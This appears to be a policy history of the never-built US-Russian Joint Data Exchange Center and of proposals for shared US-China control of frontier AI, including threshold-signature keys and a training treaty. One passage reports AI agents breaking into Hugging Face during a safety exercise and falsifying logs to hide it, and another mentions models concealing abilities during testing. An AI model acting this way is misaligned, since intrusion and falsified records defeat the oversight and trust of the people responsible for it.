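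The Clinton administration argued that the JDEC would reduce the danger of a launch based on a false warning and give each country more confidence in the other's system. This described the centre's purpose but did not answer Forden's objection. A better reply was that the JDEC could help outside a crisis, which Steinbruner partly accepted when he wrote that the centre would probably be modestly helpful in normal times. The false alarms of 1979 and 1995 did not come at the height of a crisis, and nobody at the JDEC would have had much reason to lie about a research rocket. Russian officers could also have compared American reports with their own radar data over months of routine launches and learned how accurate the reports were. This would have helped them recognise ordinary mistakes, though it would not have proved that the Americans would be honest on the day of an attack.

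American data would also have been more believable when it concerned other countries, since Washington would usually have had no motive to hide an Iranian or North Korean missile launch towards Russia. Some Russian specialists wanted to begin with detailed information on one such country, because they thought the Americans would be more open about Iran than about their own forces. But American satellites worked the same way everywhere, so detailed reports on Iran would have shown Russia a good deal about how they would perform against Russian missiles. The memorandum postponed sharing data on other countries until Phase III.

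Forden's criticism was strongest as an argument against relying on the JDEC alone. The Congressional Budget Office had suggested combining the options, so that American data would help immediately while Russia built better satellites. But Washington did little to help Russia improve its own warning system. In March 1999 it cancelled the joint satellite research, and the two radars it offered to help with faced south, away from the gaps in coverage over the Atlantic and Pacific. Some Russian experts concluded that the Americans wanted to use the centre to study the weaknesses of Russia's warning system and had little intention of helping to fix them.

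## Why the Joint Data Exchange Center never opened, 2000 to 2026

The United States and Russia planned to open the JDEC in June 2001, a year after signing the memorandum, but they never began to build it. They had not agreed who would owe Russian taxes on American equipment or who would pay for any damage at the site, and their own rules barred construction until they settled the question of damage. Their lawyers were still negotiating in 2008. By then the two governments were also quarrelling about American missile defences in Europe, and the memorandum's ten-year term ended in June 2010.

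### Two unfinished articles

The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2000) divided the costs equally. Article 9 left customs duties, taxes and fees for the two governments to settle once they had designed the centre. Article 15 gave the Joint Commission the question of liability for damage and allowed only design work until agreements on liability were in force.

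Only the liability question could legally stop construction. Taxes mattered because the computers and communications equipment the Americans supplied would have to pass through Russian customs.

Under Article 15, the Joint Commission could act only if both governments agreed, so the project could very easily stall without anyone deciding to stop it. A disagreement over one sentence about damages was enough to keep construction from starting. Article 17 let the governments amend the memorandum in the same commission, so they could fairly easily have started building under temporary rules while the lawyers kept negotiating, but they apparently never tried.

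The tax dispute affected whether the two governments would split the centre's cost equally. Suppose the centre cost $7 million, the estimate for converting the school, and each government supplied half. If Russia charged a hypothetical 20 per cent tax on the American half, the United States would spend $4.2 million, of which $0.7 million would go to the Russian treasury. Russia's net cost would fall to $2.8 million, and the United States would pay 60 per cent of the total instead of the agreed 50 per cent.

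The delay also held up the December 2000 agreement on announcing launches in advance. According to Bleek (2001), the two governments had a year to carry it out, a period they had timed to match the centre's opening.

### From two months to seven years

In 2001, Fox News (2015, the year given on its website) quoted Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, on the cause of the delay. He told a seminar that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. "It essentially boils down to diplomatic issues," he said. If the two governments could resolve them within two months, the centre might open for testing at the end of 2002.

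American officials also worried about setting a precedent. Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction (Nunn-Lugar) programme, the United States was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. In a 1992 agreement, Russia had exempted this aid from its taxes and given up most claims against the United States and its contractors. If Washington accepted weaker terms for the JDEC, Moscow could ask for them in much larger projects. Russian officials could reasonably reply that Nunn-Lugar was aid, whereas the JDEC was a joint facility, with each side paying half.

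The change of presidents slowed the project further. Fox News reported that it lost momentum as Clinton left office and George W. Bush reviewed policy towards Moscow. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*, which summarises Steinbruner's study, says that Bush's inauguration "effectively suspended the project". This slightly overstates the effect, since Jamison still hoped for a settlement after Bush took office. But the new administration was much more interested in missile defence, and in December 2001 it announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty.

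At Jamison's seminar, Hank Cooper, who had run the SDI office under the first President Bush, suggested offering Russia help with early warning in return for concessions on missile defence. This would have made the project depend on the issue that most divided the two governments, which happened anyway a few years later.

Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* reports that Admiral James Ellis, who led US Strategic Command from 2001 to 2004, blamed the hold on several unresolved issues, including cost-sharing and liability. Full delegations met in June 2007. In May 2008, in Oslo, the Americans gave Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Kislyak, a draft statement on liability and taxes. The lawyers discussed it the following month at the Foreign Ministry in Moscow.

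### The drunken visitor

The best account of those talks is a U.S. State Department cable published by WikiLeaks, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). It was unclassified but marked as sensitive, and it gives only the American version. The deputy head of the American delegation was Phil Jamison of the Pentagon, presumably the same official who in 2001 had hoped for a settlement within two months.

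The two sides first disagreed about what they had decided a year earlier, in 2007. John Arbogast, the State Department lawyer who led the Americans, understood that they had chosen a 2006 protocol for a joint programme to dispose of weapons plutonium as the model for the liability rules. Colonel Yevgeny Il'in of the Russian Defence Ministry said they had only asked lawyers to review the protocol. Alexander Bavykin, who led the Russians, did not see why an office building needed rules written for nuclear material.

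Bavykin asked what damage the Americans had in mind. Arbogast said they did not expect a catastrophe, but a drunken visitor might destroy computer equipment, there might be an accident in the car park, or a fault in the building's design might make a terrorist attack do more harm to the neighbourhood.

By the end of the day, the positions were roughly these:

| Question | American draft | Russian answer |
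|---|---|---|
| Claims by one government against the other | Both give them up | Accepted, subject to approval by superiors |
| Claims against American government employees | Given up, with some exceptions | Accepted on the same condition |
| Claims against American contractors | Given up | Refused; insurance and Russian law should deal with them |
| Claims against Russian subcontractors | Not protected | Agreed |
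| Claims by outsiders | NATO's rules for forces visiting partner countries | Il'in objected that the JDEC had nothing to do with NATO's partnership programme |
| Taxes on what the Americans brought in | None on "any" equipment, supplies, materials or services | None on "necessary" items, and no exemption for contractors |

Arbogast's examples would have raised different legal questions. If a Russian guest had wrecked American computers, the waiver both sides accepted would have barred Washington from claiming against the Russian government. If an American officer had run over a Russian cook in the car park, the officer would have had the same immunity as embassy staff, and the cook would have needed another way to get compensation. Under NATO's rules, when visiting forces injure someone while on duty, the host country compensates the victim and can recover most of the money from their government.

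The design fault could have been much more expensive, because the neighbours might have sued the firm responsible. Jamison expected an American firm to manage the project and Russian subcontractors to supply most of the workers. After eight years, the main remaining dispute was therefore how far to protect perhaps one American company.

Bavykin thought contractors should buy insurance. He said his ministry could not tell the Duma, the lower house of parliament, that Russian or foreign firms would be immune. A Pentagon lawyer pointed out that leaving contractors out of the tax exemption would also bring back the problem of unequal costs for the Americans, because a contractor that had to pay Russian taxes would add them to its bill.

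The Russians wanted to look at the contractors again once there was a new site, so the governments were evidently no longer relying on the school. The Russians also reserved the right to propose other changes, and the tax terms had to go to the Finance Ministry. Il'in said a Russian delegation could not come to Washington in July, and Arbogast suggested meeting in Moscow in early August to discuss taxes.

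That meeting probably never took place. Russia and Georgia went to war on 8 August, which, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, led to the suspension of American-Russian military exchanges. The two sides had nearly agreed on government claims only weeks before the suspension.

### Russian radars for an American shield

By then missile defence was already complicating the JDEC. In 2007 the Bush administration was planning to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against long-range missiles that Iran might build. In *Missile Defense*, a collection of studies by Russian and Western experts, Arbatov and Dvorkin (2013) describe Moscow's fear that the radar would monitor European Russia as far as the Urals.

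In June 2007 President Putin offered Bush the use of a Russian early warning radar at Gabala, in Azerbaijan, in place of the Czech one. In early July, days after the JDEC delegations had met, he added a new radar at Armavir in southern Russia to the offer and proposed data exchange centres in Moscow and Brussels. Putin was in effect offering to open the centre as part of a joint defence, while the lawyers were still discussing it as a separate project.

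Gabala was well placed to watch Iran. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian major general, writes that it could detect an Iranian test launch within 110 seconds, which no American early warning radar could match. But an early warning radar only has to show that a missile is coming and roughly where it is heading. An interceptor needs much more precise tracking, which the Czech radar was meant to provide. The Americans were willing to add Russian data to their plan, but Putin wanted the data to replace it.

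Russia also proposed that Europe build a single missile defence by 2020, with every European state, including neutral ones, given equal access to its control. NATO did not respond, according to the same book. In October 2007 American officials suggested that Russian officers might be able to monitor the Polish and Czech sites. Russian officials complained that the written version offered them much less. Reagan's officials had tried to narrow his promise to share SDI in a similar way.

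Barack Obama cancelled the Polish and Czech plan in September 2009. He replaced it with smaller interceptors, first on ships and later on land in Romania and Poland, and planned to improve them in four phases until 2020. He and President Dmitry Medvedev had agreed at a Moscow summit in July 2009 to intensify their efforts to establish the JDEC. Their officials met ten times over the following year in a working group on arms control and security.

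According to Collina's *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, Clinton had wanted the centre mainly to support Russia's weak warning system, while Obama's officials saw sharing warning data as a way to advance cooperation on missile defence. This gave the American government a new reason to care about the centre, but the centre would have lost its main purpose if the two countries could not agree on missile defence.

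### The end of the ten years

The memorandum's term ended on 4 June 2010, and neither government appears to have announced an extension. On 24 June Obama and Medvedev said their countries were still working to establish "a mechanism" for exchanging launch data and that experts would meet soon. Shortly afterwards, Collina called the JDEC unrealised and mentioned no extension. Unless the governments extended it privately, the memorandum had expired, and they would have needed a new agreement to build the centre.

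The timing was odd, because Russia had even fewer warning satellites than in 1998. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces counted three of these satellites in April 2010 and two in September. The Russians may not have thought American data worth much effort, as Forden had predicted. They were also repairing their radar network without American help, and by 2009 the new radar at Armavir had closed one gap.

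Both countries had simpler ways to announce launches, none of which needed a shared building. In May 2010 the United States agreed to notify other countries of most of its ballistic missile tests and satellite launches. Russia had done so for years under the Hague Code of Conduct but had stopped in 2008, complaining that the Americans and others were not doing the same. In October 2010 *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* reported that Russia and China were to exchange launch notices.

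### Who would fire

In November 2010 NATO and Russia agreed in principle to cooperate on missile defence in Europe. Medvedev proposed dividing the work by sector. The Russian military analyst Alexander Golts explained in The Moscow Times' *Deja Vu* that Russia would shoot down missiles crossing its territory toward Europe, and NATO would shoot down those crossing its territory toward Russia. The apparent aim was to keep NATO's interceptors from pointing at Russian missiles.

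NATO refused to rely on a country outside the alliance to defend its members. Dvorkin supported cooperation but thought the plan was badly prepared, and he pointed out that it could have put the Baltic states under Russian protection. He also thought it made little technical sense. A missile has to be hit within minutes, and a command post that first had to work out whose sector the missile was in would waste that time. He wanted a computer to choose whichever interceptor had the best chance, Russian or Western.

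Dvorkin's automatic system would have been better at hitting missiles, but it assumed considerable political trust. NATO's computers would have had to accept targets from Russian sensors, and Russia would have had to believe that nobody could set the system to fire at Russian missiles. Steven Pifer, a former American arms control negotiator, thought the hardest question was "who pulls the trigger". Moscow wanted to run the defence jointly, but Collina's sources said that a dual key, which would give both sides control over when interceptors were launched, did not seem to be on offer.

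After NATO rejected the sectors, Russia asked for legally binding guarantees that the defence would never be used against its strategic missiles. Golts thought Moscow might have settled for a promise to keep American interceptor ships out of the Arctic, where they might in theory hit Russian missiles heading for the United States. He asked why Washington would refuse if the defence was only for use against Iran. His argument was strong, but a legal limit would also have applied to later ships and interceptors, against threats that nobody could predict. Republicans in Congress strongly opposed any limits. In June 2010 the Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates, had already assured the Senate that nothing in the American proposals would limit the country's plans.

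NATO instead offered two joint centres, one for sharing data and one for planning, and invited Russian experts to watch missile defence tests. Russia rejected these offers as insufficient, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russia Missile Defense Talks Deadlock*. The tests would have shown the experts what an interceptor could do that year, but Russia objected to what later versions might do. In December 2011 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said NATO would not give any outside country a veto over the system.

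Dvorkin regretted that Moscow had refused the centres. Some Russian officials feared that the Americans would take an agreement to share data as permission to deploy the rest of the system. Dvorkin replied that the Americans could deploy it anyway, and that Russia would have more influence over the design if it took part. The refusal did not stop the interceptors going to Romania and Poland over the next few years, which supports his argument.

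Medvedev announced on 23 November 2011 that he was putting an early warning radar in Kaliningrad on combat alert and might send missiles there to attack American missile defences. Putin, president again from May 2012, stayed away from NATO's summit in Chicago that month. In December 2012 Russia gave up the Gabala radar after failing to agree on a new rent with Azerbaijan. In March 2013 the Pentagon cancelled the fourth phase of Obama's plan, the phase Moscow had objected to most because its interceptors might have had some ability to hit long-range missiles. Russian officials said this was not enough and still wanted guarantees. Russia paused the talks with NATO that October.

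### After Crimea

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia on 1 April, and Congress soon restricted the Pentagon's spending on military cooperation with Russia, with exceptions. The Pentagon was the American agency responsible for the JDEC, so even a new agreement would have faced this restriction.

Later that year Russia's last old warning satellites stopped working, and for much of 2015 it apparently had none. The JDEC's supporters had feared this situation. But relations between Russia and the United States were at their worst since the Cold War, so there would also have been the most reason for Forden's doubt that Moscow would believe American data.

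Russia launched the first satellite of a new early warning system in November 2015. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* lists six launches by 2026 and reports that four of the satellites may have been working in January. Four are probably enough to watch all possible launch areas continuously, but reliable detection may need ten. In October 2019, Putin disclosed that Russian companies were also helping China build an early warning system, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Exports Its Missile Early Warning Knowhow to China*.

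The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made a shared centre in Moscow politically impossible for Washington. Regular high-level talks between the American and Russian militaries had already stopped in 2021. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Pentagon announced on 5 February 2026 that these talks would resume, so that each side could explain its military movements to the other. The Moscow Times' *The US and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again* (2026) notes that the two sides had still made occasional calls. The US military command for Europe represents the American side in the new channel. The newspaper considers it a poor choice for discussing strategic nuclear weapons, although the two governments could widen the talks later.

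Neither government has announced a plan to revive the JDEC. The two governments still notify each other of ballistic missile launches through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but they do not exchange data from their warning systems. The JDEC never had a staff, although the Clinton Presidential Library's archival guide *Joint Data Exchange Center* describes it as "staffed 24 hours a day".

### Legal detail or lack of interest

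One explanation is that legal problems stopped the centre from opening. American officials named taxes or liability as the obstacle in 2001, under Admiral Ellis and again in 2008, and Article 15 did forbid construction until the liability question was solved. Dvorkin gives a slightly different account, saying that most of the work for the centre was done and that it failed for various minor reasons, including the American plan to filter the data. He wanted the two sides to agree on the filters beforehand or do the filtering together, though neither would have helped to start construction.

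Other projects with Russia overcame similar legal problems:

| Project | How it dealt with damage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nunn-Lugar aid, from 1992 | Russia gave up most claims, including those against American contractors | The agreement lasted until 2013 |
| International Space Station, agreement of 1998 | The partners gave up claims against each other and each other's contractors, except for deliberate wrongdoing | The station is still in use |
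| Plutonium disposition, agreement of 2000 | A protocol in 2006 settled liability after years of dispute | Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 |
| NATO-Russia air traffic data, ready by 2011 | Russia and NATO countries each used centres on their own territory | NATO suspended the project in 2014 |

Bavykin's argument about parliament is weakest on the space station agreement. The Duma ratified that agreement in 2000, so it had already accepted a treaty that stopped the Russian government from suing some foreign contractors. The waiver still let injured people sue, however, which may have worried Bavykin. Nunn-Lugar supports his argument better, because the Duma never ratified that agreement and the Russian government had to apply it provisionally. The warhead exchanges under WSSX also had a waiver, but it covered only information, not a building.

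The plutonium dispute shows that a liability problem can delay even a project that both governments consider important. Each had promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. The United States wanted liability protection like that in the Nunn-Lugar agreement, while Russia wanted the right to make claims over deliberate acts. The dispute caused a related agreement on technical work to lapse in 2003. The two governments kept negotiating until they agreed on a protocol, which gave the JDEC's lawyers most of the text they needed. Russia then accepted much of that text in a single day in June 2008, subject to approval.

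The air traffic project avoided most of the problem because neither side had to build anything on the other's territory, and data about a hijacked airliner was much less sensitive than data about missiles. It connected coordination centres in Warsaw and Moscow so that each side could track aircraft that terrorists might have seized. Military Periscope's *Air Terrorism System With Russia Shows Progress* (2010) reported that the centres had access to each other's data a year before the system was due to start. In June 2011 Polish and Russian fighters practised intercepting the same aircraft.

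The United States considered a similar workaround for the JDEC, a "virtual" centre in which duty officers in each country would exchange warning data over a secure internet connection. It would have needed no building or contractor and avoided most of the taxes. Dvorkin preferred to have the officers in one room because he thought they would be less likely to misunderstand each other, and meeting face to face also had political value. A virtual centre would still have been better than none, but the governments did not set one up either.

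This evidence suggests that the legal dispute caused the delay and that the leaders' lack of interest prolonged it. The lawyers had good reason to defend the precedents they cared about, and none of them had the authority to decide that a warning centre was worth accepting a weaker precedent. A president could have made that decision with little to lose. Bush and Putin met many times while the dispute continued, and apparently neither ordered his officials to settle it. The two governments also let the memorandum expire, which is further evidence of neglect, since an extension would have cost nothing and would not have committed either side to start building.

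Lack of interest is a weaker explanation for the years after 2008. Obama and Medvedev wanted to share warning data, but they made it part of missile defence cooperation, where the two sides had a substantive disagreement over control that lawyers could not have resolved. Moscow may also have welcomed a reason to keep Americans from learning more about its failing satellites, as it had been unwilling to connect its warning system to the temporary centre in Colorado. There is little direct evidence for this, and Bavykin told the Americans in 2008 that it was important to have the JDEC working soon.

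If the centre had opened in 2002, it might not have survived the break over Crimea. NATO suspended the air traffic project, which was less sensitive and already working. American officers at the JDEC would have worked beside Russian ones in Moscow every day, and would have needed visas from a government that was expelling American diplomats. But by then Russian officers would have had about twelve years of routine launches in which to see how accurate the American reports were, including the years when Russia had only a few satellites left.

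## Proposals for joint control of frontier AI, 2019 to 2026

Some American policymakers want an AI version of the permissive action link (PAL), the nuclear lock that Washington described to Moscow in the 1960s. In 2019 Jason Matheny, a former head of a US intelligence research agency who had founded a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called for a PAL for AI. He was also a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended that the United States affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, seek the same promise from Russia and China, and hold talks with both countries about how AI might make a crisis more dangerous.

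None of this would have let a rival stop an American AI system. Later proposals go further and include a joint US-Chinese laboratory and a council of the two countries to govern AI training. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on much less. They plan to hold talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, and they have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The US government says the promise also covers other major military action.

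### A lock or a second key

The AI equivalent of a PAL might be a lock on a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A developer could encrypt the weights and split the code that unlocks them between two employees, or between itself and its government. This would protect the model against thieves and disloyal staff. Each country could lock its own models and describe the idea to the other, as John McNaughton did with PALs in his 1962 speech, without either gaining control over the other's models.

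Unlike a lock on a warhead, a lock on AI would also have to resist the system it controls. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents, which ran on OpenAI models, falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

A joint AI key would address a different fear, that a rival will build a much more powerful system first. A national lock cannot ease this fear, because the rival's government can open its own lock. With a joint key, that government would need its adversary's consent. The closest nuclear precedent is therefore the dual key on the Thor missiles, although Thor's keyholders were allies. The PAL disclosures are a good precedent for telling China how to secure its models, but a poor one for giving China a key to American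 models, because they gave Moscow no say over American weapons.

### What the keyholders would sign

A joint key could control a training run, the release of a model, or the chips themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that national regulators might eventually have to approve frontier training runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. With a joint key, a second government would also have to approve each run. Frontier runs take months and each company starts only one or two a year, so most could wait a few weeks for a decision. But both governments would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do.

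Belfield also thought regulators might use independent tests to decide whether a company could release a high-risk model. Keyholders would know much more about the model at this stage, but the developer would already have it and could use it internally or lose it to a thief.

A chip licence would cover more uses, because the chip would stop working for any purpose unless its licence was renewed regularly, for example every month. But refusing to renew it would also shut down any hospital or bank software running on the chip.

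In each case, the authorisation could be a threshold signature. An ordinary digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. A threshold scheme splits the secret key into *n* shares, so that any *k* of the keyholders, but no fewer, can sign together.

When *k* is 2, the secret can be pictured as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each keyholder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point is not enough to narrow down the secret at all, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. For a larger *k*, the scheme uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

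In a well-designed scheme, the keyholders never have to show each other their shares or put the secret together. If a training run needed the consent of both Washington and Beijing, the steps might be:

1. The developer submits a request that names the chips, the amount of computing, the purpose and the dates.
2. Each government reviews the request and, if it agrees, uses its share to compute a partial signature on that exact text.
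3. The developer combines the two partial signatures into a complete one.
4. The chips check the complete signature against a public key in their hardware, and run only the amount of computing that the request allows.

The signature is mathematically extremely hard to forge, but it cannot prove that the developer described the run honestly. It also offers no protection if the owner can alter the chips to skip the check.

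The number of keyholders (*n*) and the number who must sign (*k*) determine who can block an action. If there are two keyholders and both must sign, each has a veto. Adding a neutral third keyholder and requiring any two signatures would prevent a single government from blocking everything, but it would also let the other two keyholders outvote either rival. Moscow rejected the prospect of being outvoted when it came up at the United Nations in 1946, and a government that expected to lose such votes would probably do the same.

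### How often two keyholders would be wrong

Suppose two keyholders each wrongly approve 5 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. A request passes only if both approve it, so a dangerous request has a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, chance of passing. A safe request has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, chance, which means the two keyholders together block 19 per cent of safe requests.

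If 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a single keyholder would on average approve one of them and block 98 safe requests. Two keyholders would approve a dangerous request in only about one such batch in twenty, but would block an average of 186 safe requests per batch.

The two governments' mistakes would probably not be independent. Both would rely on much the same information from the developer, and a model that hid a dangerous ability during testing could mislead them both. If *p* is each keyholder's chance of making a mistake and *c* is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both make the mistake is *p*² + *c* × *p*(1 − *p*). The table uses a correlation of 0.5 for partly shared mistakes.

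| Who must approve | Dangerous requests that pass | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two, independent mistakes | 0.25% | 19% |
| Both of two, partly shared mistakes | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| Both of two, identical mistakes | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of three, independent mistakes | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Requiring approval from any two of three keyholders lets through fewer unsafe requests and blocks fewer safe ones than relying on a single keyholder. It also blocks far fewer safe requests than giving each of two keyholders a veto. This rule would lead to the fewest mistakes overall, but it would also take away each rival's veto.

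The example also assumes that Washington and Beijing judge every request on its merits. In practice, each would want most of its own country's requests to pass. If each approved all of them, the rival's review would be the only real check, and the error rates would go back to 5 and 10 per cent.

The rival could then use its key to hold the other country back. If Beijing refused half of the safe American requests it would otherwise approve, 55 per cent of all safe American requests would fail instead of 10 per cent. Washington could do the same to Chinese requests, and the threat of retaliation might deter both sides. It might also lead them to trade approvals, and then dangerous requests would pass along with safe ones.

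Obstruction would be hard to prove. An honest keyholder with a 10 per cent error rate would refuse four or more of 20 safe requests about 13 per cent of the time, so four refusals would not show bad faith. Belfield expected only five to ten companies to matter at the frontier. At one or two runs each a year, they would take at least a year to make 20 requests.

### From incident reports to a joint laboratory

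Measured by the five degrees of sharing, the main proposals range from sending messages to requiring joint consent:

| Proposal | Degree of sharing | What the rival could do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Notifying the other side | See what the sender reports |
| Shared testing practice | Exchanging data, or transferring some technology if it includes the tests | See how the other side tests its models |
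| Joint laboratory | Transferring technology and co-staffing | See the work and take part |
| Treaty limiting AI training | Joint consent for some training, if both states must approve it | Inspect, and possibly block |
| Keys to each other's chips | Joint consent | Block |

For an incident channel to work, the two governments would have to agree on what to report. VOA asked several specialists what that might include. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Only Triolo's description would cover an agent that broke into a database and did no damage.

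Triolo added that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Otherwise an official might learn of an incident only after the other country had noticed it.

A government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The JDEC's critics raised a similar concern about American warning data. But a message about an AI incident could contain details that the victim can check, such as the addresses of the computers involved and how to shut the agent out. These details would help the victim even if it did not believe the explanation.

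Chinese and American specialists might go a little further by comparing how they test a model's ability to help make biological weapons and how they decide that a result is serious. Sharing the tests themselves is riskier, because they may contain dangerous information and because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass. The specialists could discuss only their methods. But if both countries adopted the same methods, they would tend to miss the same dangers, which would make a second key less useful.

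In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system. Each government could impose these requirements on its own companies, so neither would need a key to the other country's systems.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) made a much bolder proposal to merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and have both governments put their AI investment into the merged laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. Each country would get roughly half of the computing power needed to run models.

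Goldstein and Salib argued that a race for the best AI is dangerous because a country that falls behind might attack before its rival becomes unbeatable. They thought disarmament would mean giving up too much, since the same models have enormous civilian value. But a model is software, so the leading country can share it at almost no cost. Reagan's offer to share SDI would have left the Soviet Union vulnerable while it built the defence, whereas China could start running an American model almost as soon as it received a copy, provided it had enough chips.

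They recognised that a promise to share would not be credible on its own, because either country could keep a better model secret. They proposed making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that a country with access to it would always be at the frontier. The weakness is that a secret national project could use everything the joint laboratory discovered and add its own improvements. If both governments put most of their computing into the laboratory, a secret project would have little computing left, but each government would need a way to check that the other had done so.

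The United States would also have to give up its advantage in chips. Goldstein and Salib would reply that in return it would gain protection against losing the race or provoking a war. That argument is more persuasive to a government that thinks it might lose, and the American government believes it is winning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, observed that China is close enough to think it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to accept parity.

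The laboratory might also manage dangerous models more carefully, because it would have less reason to hurry. But a hidden flaw in its base model would reach both countries at once. The laboratory also would not give either country a key, since each would have its own copy of the model and could use it as it liked.

### A treaty on training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop the race to build superintelligence instead of sharing its results. The treaty might delay such AI, which would be substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

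The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. Belfield puts the training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, already twenty times the limit.

Inspectors would have to work fast. Assuming, for illustration, that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would pass the lower threshold in less than three hours and the upper one in about twelve days. The draft therefore relies on finding and registering the chips before anyone starts a forbidden run. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Monitors would then check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

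An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Training runs between the two thresholds come closest to a joint AI key, because they would need approval from the authorities of a coalition led by the two rivals. The council's voting rules and how much it delegated to officials would determine whether either country could block a run alone. Neither country could conduct runs above the upper threshold, even with the other's approval.

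Better algorithms let developers get more from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit on computing protects less each year. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition change the thresholds and would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. These measures would help, but a few researchers with an idea are much harder to find than a building full of chips. The draft proposes interviews and whistleblower protection, which might deter large secret projects more than small ones.

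They also admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of secrets through inspection and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They reply that continuing the race would be worse. The strength of this argument depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, but a government that thought the chance was one in 10,000, or that it could control the systems it built, would see little reason to accept these drawbacks. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

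Belfield's plan for a Secure Chips Agreement includes some of what a joint key would need, such as a register of advanced chips, random audits and security features on the chips themselves. It would build on American export controls, and only countries with approved AI regulation could import the chips. This is closer to a single key held by the exporters, because China would be restricted without having a similar power over American data centres. For a true joint key, the United States would have to accept the same restriction on its own chips.

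### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. This was close to what the National Security Commission on AI had recommended, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would begin talks on AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work out a protocol, particularly to keep the most capable models away from non-state groups.

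China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the session. Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

The two announcements were almost identical except for the name of the technology. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House expected the next exchange by November, and the State Council expected it in November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, in its public answer on the name, said only that it respected the American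 wording. The disagreement is minor for a dialogue, but an agreement on incidents would need a common definition of the systems it covered.

In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, he thought future talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

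Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action on its own. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. The agreement Bessent described does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. By contrast, the US-Soviet agreement of 1971 on preventing accidental war was a signed text, though it let each side choose its own safeguards.

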